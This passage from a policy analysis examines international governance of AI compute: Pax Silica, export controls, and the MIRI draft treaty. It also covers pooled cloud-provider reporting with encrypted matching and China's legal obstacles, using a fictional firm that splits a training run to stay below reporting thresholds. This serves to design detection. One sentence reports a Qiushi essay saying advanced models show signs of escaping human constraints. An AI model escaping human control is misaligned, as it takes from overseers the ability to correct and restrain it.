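The newest small group is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. The EU joined on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). By August there were 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

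On paper, Pax Silica's signatories are a promising group for common customer checks. Heim and Egan wanted American diplomats to start with Britain, the EU, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, and at least six of those seven have now signed. But Pax Silica's stated aims concern minerals, energy, chips, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and do not include checks on who rents compute.

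The declaration is also non-binding and introduces no new chip policies (Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*). Members have mostly used the initiative for investment and trade. At least three have promised money (Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*), and one planned project, Pax Pass, would serve partners that ship AI products through Panama (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)).

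A further declaration in November 2026 came closer to security policy. The United States and nine partners set up five working groups on protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure, but imposed no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)). One of these groups could consider customer checks, but nobody appears to have proposed this.

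Membership has not earned Singapore much trust so far. It was a founding signatory, yet the US rule that month named it among five countries with a higher risk of diversion, and it had to ask for "trusted access" to the chips (Digital Journal's *Singapore seeks 'trusted access' to AI chips after new U.S. curbs* (2026)). Other governments may reasonably wonder what they would gain by checking customers for the US government.

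Trade agreements might provide a stronger incentive. A Lowy Institute essay, which Huxiu's *国际AI治理，区域国家集团在中美狭缝之间先达成了共识* (2026) presents in Chinese, argues that small, like-minded groups act faster than global ones and can make AI rules binding by tying them to market access. A provider that ignored customer checks could then lose the right to sell in other members' markets.

### Which features to borrow

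Refusal notices are the easiest feature to adopt because each government still makes its own decisions. China could plausibly accept them if members limited the notices to shared grounds, such as forged papers, a concealed owner or a false account of what the compute is for. A Chinese parent company could not be one of those grounds, though the United States and its allies could still notify each other of refusals made for that reason.

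A no-undercut rule would suit compute too, but it would need a deadline. Export officials can spend months on a licence, but a company waiting for chips may lose its place in the queue. If the country that issued the denial notice doesn't explain its decision within, say, ten working days, the second country should be free to approve the customer.

Common lists would help settle which chips count and how to add up their processing performance, but not which customers are dangerous. Members should let a large majority update the list rather than requiring consensus. A government that disagreed with an update could keep its old list for its own licences but would still report under the new one.

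The regimes offer much less help with members that don't meet their commitments. A government could send plenty of notices about minor customers and quietly approve Ternwick, and nobody would be entitled to inspect the file under Wassenaar's rules.

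## Pooling provider reports in an international agency

Export-control regimes let governments warn one another about a customer, but nobody adds up what that customer rents in different countries or inspects a government's files. An international agency could do both, but none exists for compute. Under most published plans for one, the agency would get its information from governments and AI developers, and cloud providers would have only a small role.

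### One training run in three countries

Suppose that the members of an agreement require providers to report any customer who uses more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Longmere, a fictional company, wants to train a model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It divides the work equally among three subsidiaries, which rent chips from different providers in Poland, Singapore and Canada. Each subsidiary needs about 11,300 H100s for 120 days at 34% utilization. Each provider counts 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so none of them has to file a report.

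Training one model at three distant sites at once requires very fast connections, but Longmere could avoid needing them by using the sites in turn. It could rent 34,000 chips in Poland for 40 days, copy the partly trained model to Singapore, and finish in Canada. The three totals would be the same.

Providers have to start reporting well below the size of run that members care about, because an agency can't combine reports that providers never file. If they reported every customer above 10^25 FLOP, Longmere would have to split its run among at least 12 providers to avoid being reported. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would need at least 120, but the agency would also receive reports on every company that kept slightly more than 1,000 H100s busy for a month.

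The agency also needs the reports early. The table shows the running totals if Longmere uses all three sites at once and providers report every 30 days.

| Day | Each provider's total (FLOP) | Combined total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 60 | 2 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| 90 | 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 120 | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

If a report takes ten days to reach the agency, the first combined total above 10^26 arrives on day 130, after the run has ended. The agency could instead use the 50% warning that Egan and Heim proposed for single providers. The combined total passes 5 × 10^25 on day 50, appears in the day-60 reports and reaches the agency on day 70, with 50 days of training left. Under the audits Avellar and Grunewald propose for US export controls, providers would report each customer's total only twice a year. If Longmere started on 1 January, it would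 finish at the end of April, and the authorities would learn of it in July.

### From the provider to a finding

The Polish reseller's report would contain Ternwick's registration number and ownership chain, the type and number of chips, the chip-hours and the dates, but not Ternwick's code or data. The American hyperscaler behind the reseller would report the same chips under the reseller's name, so both reports would need a shared account number to keep the agency from counting the chips twice.

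The Polish authority would check Ternwick's details against the Portuguese company register, keep the full customer file and send a shorter record to the agency. The agency would group the records by ultimate parent and add up the compute. It would then compare the total with what Longmere had declared as a developer.

The agency should send a query if the combined total passes the warning level and nobody has declared a training run. It should also send one if the developer's figure is much lower than the providers' and experiments or serving customers can't explain the gap. In Longmere's case, the agency would ask the Polish, Singaporean and Canadian authorities what the three subsidiaries were doing. The answer could be innocent, since the subsidiaries might be training three separate models or serving finished ones to the public. But if they had used the sites in turn, a transfer of several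 terabytes from Poland to Singapore around day 40 would need explaining.

National inspectors would normally visit first, since they already have legal powers over the provider. If their answer didn't satisfy the agency, its own inspectors could examine the provider's bills and cluster records on site. The agency's inspectors would report what they found, and a council of member governments would decide whether anyone had broken the agreement. Keeping the inspection separate from the decision would make it harder for a government to change the findings because it disliked the consequences.

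### Matching customers without sharing every name

All of this depends on three countries recognising the same company. Names are unreliable because spellings, translations and legal suffixes vary. National registration numbers are better, but Ternwick and its two sister companies each have a different one, so the report also has to include an identifier for Longmere. One candidate is the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis and that many companies already have.

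Governments may not want to give an agency, or one another, a list of every large customer. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers exchange selected indicators of suspicious activity, as American banks do to detect fraud. Encryption could reduce what providers have to disclose.

A simple approach would be to replace each identifier with a hash, a fixed-length code that nobody can directly turn back into the original. This gives little protection to a nine-digit number like those of Portuguese companies, because a computer could hash all billion possibilities within minutes and compare the results with the codes on the list.

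Private set intersection, the method Heim and Egan suggested for cloud companies, adds secret keys. In one common version, Poland, Singapore and Canada choose secret numbers *p*, *s* and *c*. Poland converts Longmere's identifier into a large number *h*, raises it to the power *p*, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a huge prime number that all three have agreed on. It sends the result to Singapore, which does the same with *s*, and then to Canada, which uses *c*. Entries from the other two countries make the same trip in a different order. The order makes no difference:

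((h^p)^s)^c = ((h^s)^c)^p = ((h^c)^p)^s.

All three entries for Longmere therefore become the same code, although no country has seen another's list. The agency adds up the compute for each code. If the total passes the warning level, the agency sends each country the reference number of its own entry, and officials there look up the name.

This works only if all three providers have identified Longmere as the owner. If the Singapore provider recorded a local manager instead, its entry would have a different code, and the agency would count 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26. Encryption makes such mistakes harder to notice because nobody can scan the list for similar names. A dishonest government could also invent an entry with a very large total for a foreign company, and a match would reveal that the company rented chips elsewhere. The agency should therefore ask for a bill or contract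 before it tells anyone about a match.

### The cost of a false match

Matching by name would produce many false alarms. If providers reported 2,000 customers, there would be about two million possible pairs. A program that wrongly linked one pair in 100,000 would produce about 20 false matches. If there were two real split runs to find, about nine in ten alerts would concern innocent companies.

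At $2 per chip-hour, 11,300 H100s cost about $540,000 a day, so a ten-day freeze would deprive a customer of more than $5 million worth of computing. The customer might also miss a product launch, and a foreign government would have learned something about its business. A match should therefore lead to a question, and the customer should keep using its chips while it answers.

Some false matches would come from accurate records. An investment fund might control two otherwise unrelated AI start-ups, and adding up their compute would make them look like one large developer. Grouping by ultimate owner would also treat all of a country's state-owned companies as a single customer. The agency would do better to group companies by common management and treat a shared investor as a reason to look more closely.

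### The MIRI draft treaty

The most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), aims for much more than reporting. It proposes a halt, perhaps for decades, to progress towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that warns that AI could cause human extinction.

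The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers could not add more than 10^23 FLOP of training to an existing model, and any run above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. Each third of Longmere's run would be 40 times the 10^24 FLOP limit. The limits are deliberately low because nobody can say in advance how much compute makes a model dangerous.

Chips would be monitored if they were in a "covered chip cluster", meaning one with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move all such clusters into declared sites and submit a register of their locations, serial numbers and network connections. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

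Scher and colleagues chose 16 because 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Splitting is a problem here too, because ten clusters of 16 could together reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in about 73 days if they could train one model over slow connections. The draft would count chips that work together as one cluster, even at separate sites, and would restrict research into this kind of training.

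Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the developer's government would report it to a new Coalition Technical Body and provide access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing.

An Executive Council, initially just those two countries, would decide on suspected breaches. It could demand extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions. It could also order up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites a year in any one country, and the host would have to open each site within 24 hours. But the council would need consensus, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory.

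Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it, though governments have apparently never used this procedure. The MIRI draft makes up for the veto with a more dangerous last resort, which would let any member with credible evidence take "protective actions" against a suspected project, including sabotage and military strikes on hardware, without a finding by the council.

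The draft treaty makes little use of cloud providers' customer records. Data-centre operators might have to declare their workloads, but inspectors would monitor the chips directly, so the identity of the renters would matter less. Scher and colleagues recommend cloud-based oversight mainly as preparation for the treaty. They also sketch an earlier stage in which the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs, an arrangement much closer to pooling reports in an international agency.

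### Other plans and the 21-country call

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the MIRI draft with seven other proposals. Like the MIRI draft, three of these set compute thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Providers check customers? | Reports on compute use? |
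|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | No | Yes |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 | None given | Yes | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 | No | Yes |

*A Narrow Path* is the only one of the eight with both customer checks and reports on compute use, so it comes closest to the Longmere example. The thresholds differ by a factor of 1,000, which would be a serious problem for negotiators. Longmere's run would be illegal under two of these plans and would need a licence under the other two.

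In November 2026 the online journal Just Security published a two-part model for the United States and China. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can limit how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that independent auditors can check. Such checks matter because restraint is much less attractive to a country that can't tell whether its rival is cheating. Cloud providers' records could help by giving auditors a figure that didn't come from the developer.

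Governments have so far been less specific. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI on 22 September 2026. The signatories, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Norway and Singapore, want companies to test models before release and let qualified outsiders assess them. They want governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI reached agreed levels of capability.

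That body could eventually receive reports on compute, but none of the signatories' requests involves cloud providers. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's G20 presidency.

### Checking declared data centres

Even perfect matching would miss a run that a provider left out of its reports. The agency could look for gaps by comparing the chip-hours a provider reports with the total its chips could supply. A data centre with 100,000 H100s can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the reported hours for customers, in-house use and idle time add up to only 57 million, the missing 15 million would be enough for about 2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. The provider could report small customers as one combined figure, without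 naming them.

Developers could supply a similar account. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log all the compute they use and publish every two weeks how much went to research, customers and other purposes. An outside auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen think that extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company had strong reasons to cheat. An error of that size is small enough to show a large shift in a company's priorities, but too large to rule out a secret training run. Six per cent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would equal about 100,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in a month. Dean and Larsen also list compute from outside the company as a loophole, which reports from cloud providers would help to close.

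A more technical method would check the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe a device that would hash all this traffic. The operator would keep the original data, and an auditor could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the matching data against the declared work. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would find at least one with a probability of

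1 − 0.999^3,200 ≈ 96%.

The auditor would never see the operator's data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. However, the method assumes that inspectors can stop anyone from adding a hidden connection or carrying results out of the building, and it does not cover undeclared data centres.

Inspectors can also check that the declared chips are really there. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 US indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly shipped servers to China and showed inspectors non-working copies with genuine-looking serial numbers. Inspectors should therefore switch machines on and examine their labels. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking for randomly chosen chips by serial number and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them in. If a provider had secretly moved a tenth of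 its chips, a random sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip about 96% of the time.

### Finding undeclared data centres

Undeclared chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI estimates that 20.2 million frontier AI chips exist. It had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but had identified the data centres for only 15% of the total, because it looked only for large sites. Working from these figures, Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China.

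Satellites and electricity records could reveal the largest sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each site would need at 40% utilization.

| H100s at the site | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 days | 1 month | Very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 1 month | 9.5 months | About 10 MW of power; cooling equipment too big for the building |
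| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 8 years | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 8 years | 79 years | A 12-metre container |

Satellite images work reasonably well for finding sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. This suits a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, because a smaller site would take most of a year or longer to reach it. The images would work poorly for enforcing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and would be nearly useless for the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about a month.

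The evidence for the 10,000-chip limit is thin. It comes from one open-source classifier that found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the figure holds only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a government might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A 10 MW load that hardly changes between day and night stands out, but metal smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have such loads. Officials have identified 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Scher and colleagues would send inspectors to suspicious sites, including every aluminium smelter if necessary. This is feasible for a few hundred buildings, but a site with 100 H100s uses about as much power as any of the millions of ordinary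 mid-sized businesses.

New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. If the agency recorded each chip when it left the factory, it would have to search only for chips made earlier. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so any older ones that stayed hidden would matter less each year. But recording new chips would require the cooperation of chipmakers, including those in China.

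### Comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already works in much the same way. Nuclear plants keep accounts of their material, governments send those accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors check them against plant records and the material itself. When material crosses a border, the IAEA compares the sender's report with the receiver's. An AI agency could do the same with chip shipments. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite.

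An AI agency would have to rely on records much more than nuclear inspectors do. They can detect a theft of plutonium because the accounts no longer balance, but a secret training run leaves every chip in its rack. Counting all the chips in a Polish data centre would not show an inspector what Ternwick had done with them last month. The amount of plutonium in a bomb also stays about the same, whereas Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of AI capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today might take about 10^25 two years from now.

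A cloud provider is usually a separate company from the customer it reports on and can check its own billing records, whereas a nuclear plant reports on itself. This advantage disappears when a developer trains on its own chips.

The IAEA's history also shows the danger of inspecting only what states declare. Iraq passed inspections for years while it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved stronger inspection rules, but each country has to accept them separately. When the IAEA asked for a special inspection in North Korea in 1993, partly because of intelligence from other governments, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's 35-government board can declare a breach and refer it to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto the response.

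### Espionage, capture and slowness

The most serious objection to the MIRI draft is that it could enable espionage. Inspectors could review a developer's training code and data, and the technical body would pass everything it received to the United States and China unfiltered. Inspectors could not take copies away, but they could remember valuable ideas. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they think a race to superintelligence is far more dangerous. Governments that don't share that view are unlikely to accept the risk.

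An agency that pooled only billing records would learn much less. It would know how many chips a developer rented and when, which competitors would want to know, but not how the developer trained its model. Encrypted matching would keep most customers' names out of its files. The agency would need more detailed evidence only after a query, and even then a method like Cankaya and colleagues' might let it test a claim without seeing the code.

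Powerful members could also capture the agency. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China would appoint its director, fund it and veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues justify this on the grounds that no AI agreement could work without both countries, which is probably true. A reporting agency could still give its staff some independence. They could send queries without a vote, and inspections could go ahead unless a large majority objected, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Companies might also have influence, because most people who understand frontier training work for them. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help but make hiring harder.

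Critics can reasonably doubt that an international body would act within the 50 days that remained in Longmere's case. The MIRI draft, however, would give a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. A query on day 70 could therefore bring an answer by day 75, and inspectors could follow soon afterwards if the council agreed quickly. The agency's director could also change a threshold immediately, for up to 30 days, without waiting for the council.

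Creating the agency would take much longer, but governments could begin without it. The Polish, Singaporean and Canadian authorities could agree on a common form and match their customers every month using the encrypted method. They would still need domestic laws that let them collect and share the reports. This small group could have found Longmere's run if all three providers had identified its owner.

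## What a common standard would require of China

Longmere could avoid the Polish, Singaporean and Canadian authorities by training its model at home in China, where only the Chinese government could demand its provider's records. China already requires cloud companies to check their customers' identities, which the United States does not, so it would already meet part of a common standard. China would find it much harder to let foreigners confirm the results.

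### What Chinese authorities already know

The Chinese provision closest to a customer check is Article 21 of the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law, in force since December 2022. It requires cloud providers, among others, to obtain a user's real identity and to refuse service to anyone who withholds it. Article 21 of the Counter-Terrorism Law and Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law (in its 2017 numbering) impose similar duties on internet businesses. These laws apply whether a customer rents one server or 30,000 chips, but they do not require the provider to find out who owns the customer. If Longmere rented through a subsidiary in Chengdu, the provider could comply by checking only the subsidiary's registration.

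The Chinese government knows more about who owns companies than compute providers do. Since November 2024, the Measures for the Administration of Beneficial Owner Information have required most companies to tell the authorities who owns or controls them. The main test is a 25% stake, as in the 2024 Commerce proposal. If nobody owns that much or controls the company in another way, the company names whoever manages it day to day. Longmere, whose five founders each own 20%, might therefore list only a manager. Banks can consult the register for their anti-money-laundering checks, but cloud companies and foreign investigators have no similar right.

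Providers also need a permit to rent out cloud capacity under the Telecommunications Regulations and the accompanying 2015 catalogue of services. Foreign cloud providers usually work through a Chinese partner, as Microsoft does with 21Vianet. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology could probably make ownership checks a condition of the permit, which would be quicker than passing a new law.

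Large clusters are hard to build without officials noticing. Since 2023, planning rules have required an energy review for new projects that will use at least 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Spread over the year, that is

5,000,000 ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 570 kilowatts.

At about 1 kilowatt per chip, a site running 570 H100s all year would reach that level. The US rule on remote access starts at about 760 H100s. The review shows where a cluster is and how much power it needs, but not who will use it, and a company that rents space in an existing building might not need a review.

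Chinese officials even have some say in how companies use foreign chips. In July 2026, they told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that the companies could buy limited numbers of Nvidia H200 chips for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running finished models, according to a report relayed in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

China does not require companies to report large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment credits it with the world's most detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models. But the main provision, Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI, applies to public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, whatever their size. A company that trained a very large model for its own use would not have to register it. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens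 U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) write that regulators have so far judged the safety of models mainly by their effect on regime security. Existing registration files therefore probably contain more about a model's political answers than about its training compute.

### What China would have to add

| Part of the standard | What China has | What it would have to add | Main legal obstacle |
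|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Real-name checks by cloud providers | The full ownership chain for large customers | Providers cannot use the register of owners |
| Training reports | Registration of some public AI services | Matching forms from developer and provider | No legal basis yet |
| State and military customers | Records inside the government | Some account of their compute | State Secrets Law, Article 13 |
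| Sending reports abroad | Case-by-case approval | Standing approval for agreed forms | Data Security Law, Article 36; Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 |
| Outside assessors | Reviews of banking rules | Access to providers and their files | Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 |

Foreigners could verify some of this without entering China. Every Chinese company has an 18-character registration code, which would work well for matching records, and publicly accessible company registers list many shareholders. The provider would still have to supply the full ownership chain.

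Customers linked to the state or the armed forces are harder to identify and report. State-owned companies register their legal representative as the beneficial owner, which does little to identify the ministry or province that controls them. Article 13 of the State Secrets Law covers defence, the armed forces and secret science and technology, so a provider that rented chips to a military institute might commit a crime by naming it. American providers have secret customers too. A workable rule might let each country report all its secret customers' compute as a single total. The agreement would need to cap that total so that a frontier training run could not go unnoticed within it, and neither military would readily accept a cap.

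Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body without official approval, and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law does the same for personal information. It is unclear whether an international agency would count as such a body. But Article 36 also lets officials handle foreign requests under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, and Article 38 of the personal information law lets personal information leave the country on terms set in a treaty. A treaty could therefore give standing approval for sending abroad a short form that lists company codes, chip types and chip-hours. A non-binding arrangement like the FATF's would fit these provisions less easily.

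Assessors would also need legal protection. Since July 2023, Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law has covered documents and data that concern national security, even if they are not state secrets. In March 2023, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that researches companies' backgrounds, and detained five Chinese employees. An assessor who asked a Chinese provider for proof of who owned a customer would be doing similar work.

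China has accepted foreign inspections before when refusing would have had serious consequences. Under a 2020 American law, Chinese companies could be expelled from US stock exchanges unless American officials could inspect their auditors. The two countries' regulators agreed on inspections in August 2022. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US audit regulator, then chose which files to inspect and examined them in Hong Kong. It reported complete access that December, and later reported serious faults in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. If a compute agreement relied on market access, state-linked companies could leave it in the same way, and those are the companies the US government worries about most.

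### The chip rule of January 2026

One US rule already calls for Chinese companies to check who uses their chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, changed the policy for exporting Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Among the conditions exporters must meet, a US laboratory has to test each shipment, and the total processing power of any chip model exported to China may not exceed half of that sold to US customers.

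The exporter must also obtain a description of the Chinese recipient's KYC procedures and submit it to the bureau. The procedures must keep military users and companies on the Entity List from accessing the chips remotely. The introduction to the rule calls for "rigorous" KYC, but the certification requires only the description. The bureau says it will check the description by any method it thinks appropriate.

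A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass on the weights of a model trained on them to anyone not named in the licence, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba, which sells cloud services and publishes its models' weights, from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on these chips.

Under the rule, Longmere's headquarters in Shanghai could qualify for case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Portugal, Ternwick, would face a presumption of denial because it has a Chinese parent.

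The rule still applies. In November 2026 the Commerce Department said its H200 licensing "is based on" the rule, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Compliance with the KYC condition is much harder to establish. In early February Nvidia had not accepted the government's wording of the condition for a sale to ByteDance, and described itself as an intermediary whose customers would have to comply (The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*). A week later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the terms non-negotiable (Lahiri 2026, *Lutnick Signals No Wiggle Room For Nvidia On China Chip Controls*). Neither side seems to have explained how they settled the dispute.

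The bureau still approved licences between December 2025 and May 2026, covering 879,000 of the more than 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to ship. Some of these approvals may predate the rule. The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), and in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, and Nvidia says it has now stopped shipping them. The recipients presumably described their KYC procedures in writing, but no public evidence shows what they wrote or that an American official has tested any recipient's procedures.

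The US government's own checks look weak. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that the Commerce Department approved to assemble H200 servers. The newspaper reported that the company's registered address in Beijing was an empty shell, and that two of its main owners appeared in Chinese corporate records for companies connected to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says it reviews every application for security risks, but three people told The Information that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). China does not seem to have hidden the warning signs about New Matrix, so American officials either missed them or decided they did not matter.

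American departments also disagree about which customers are military. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links. The chip rule defines military customers differently, so being on the list doesn't automatically rule out a licence. An international standard would need a single definition of a military-linked customer, or at least a way to report the facts without one.

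### China's stated position

China's official documents support common rules for AI but oppose restrictions on who may have the technology. The government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes both exclusive groups that hold back other countries and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. Its 2025 action plan called for unified standards for computing power, but in a passage about building infrastructure rather than supervising customers.

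In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Russia and 28 other countries joined, and China wants to use it to lead in writing AI standards, according to China Economic Review's *An AI alliance* (2026). The organization could in principle adopt a customer-identification rule, though it does not seem to have proposed one. Most large cloud companies are in non-member countries, above all the United States, so members could mainly set rules for Chinese providers and for data centres on their own territory.

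In October 2026 China's commerce ministry also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models and computing clusters. Until the final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance. The draft would cover a company that installed a restricted model on servers overseas, but not one that let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. This exemption resembles the long-standing American view that cloud access is not an export, and it gives Chinese companies no new reason to find out who their foreign users are.

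A November essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, is a more encouraging sign for an agreement. The essay, on the practical challenges of global AI governance, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but if the government shares this fear, it has its own reason to know about very large training runs, including those in California.

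### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have held official talks on AI but have agreed on very little. Their first dialogue, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a new AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. In its account, China said AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements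 after the talks.

Neither government has announced an agreement on training-run thresholds, customer checks, provider reports or inspections. The incident channel is the most useful piece for a common standard, because officials could also use it to announce a large training run or ask about a suspicious customer.

### Terms each side might accept

American chips might be a weak incentive for China to join an agreement, because Beijing is itself restricting imports of them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large imports, two people told Reuters. China has also required companies to keep most of their US-licensed allowance outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Chinese companies want more of the chips. By late October, mainland sellers were asking more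 than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. But the government would have to sign the agreement, and it is trying to reduce its dependence on American hardware. It might value an end to sudden rule changes, or easier terms for Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, more than another shipment.

The table sets out terms that would give both countries something and apply the same rules to each.

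| Issue | China would accept | The United States would accept |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Forms for civilian runs above 10^26 FLOP, including those of state-owned developers | The same forms from American developers and providers, under a new law |
| Secret customers | One total for all their compute | The same for the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
| Assessors | Sampled customer files, at an agreed place such as Hong Kong | Chinese members on teams that review American providers |
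| Use of the reports | No use to help Chinese companies copy American ones | No use as grounds for sanctions or export restrictions |
| Chips | Recipients prove who uses them | Licence decisions by a deadline, with reasons for refusals |

China would have to change its laws more than the United States would, and its secrecy rules would make any disclosure more contentious there. American developers probably carry out more runs above 10^26 FLOP than Chinese ones, so the United States would disclose more.

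The promise about how governments use the reports would be the hardest to keep. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his power under export-control law to release the licence figures for Alibaba and Tencent (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). A president who promised Beijing confidentiality might likewise be unable to stop a committee from publishing a list of Chinese customers. The agreement would therefore need either an American law protecting the reports or the encrypted matching described in the previous section, which would keep names out of American files.

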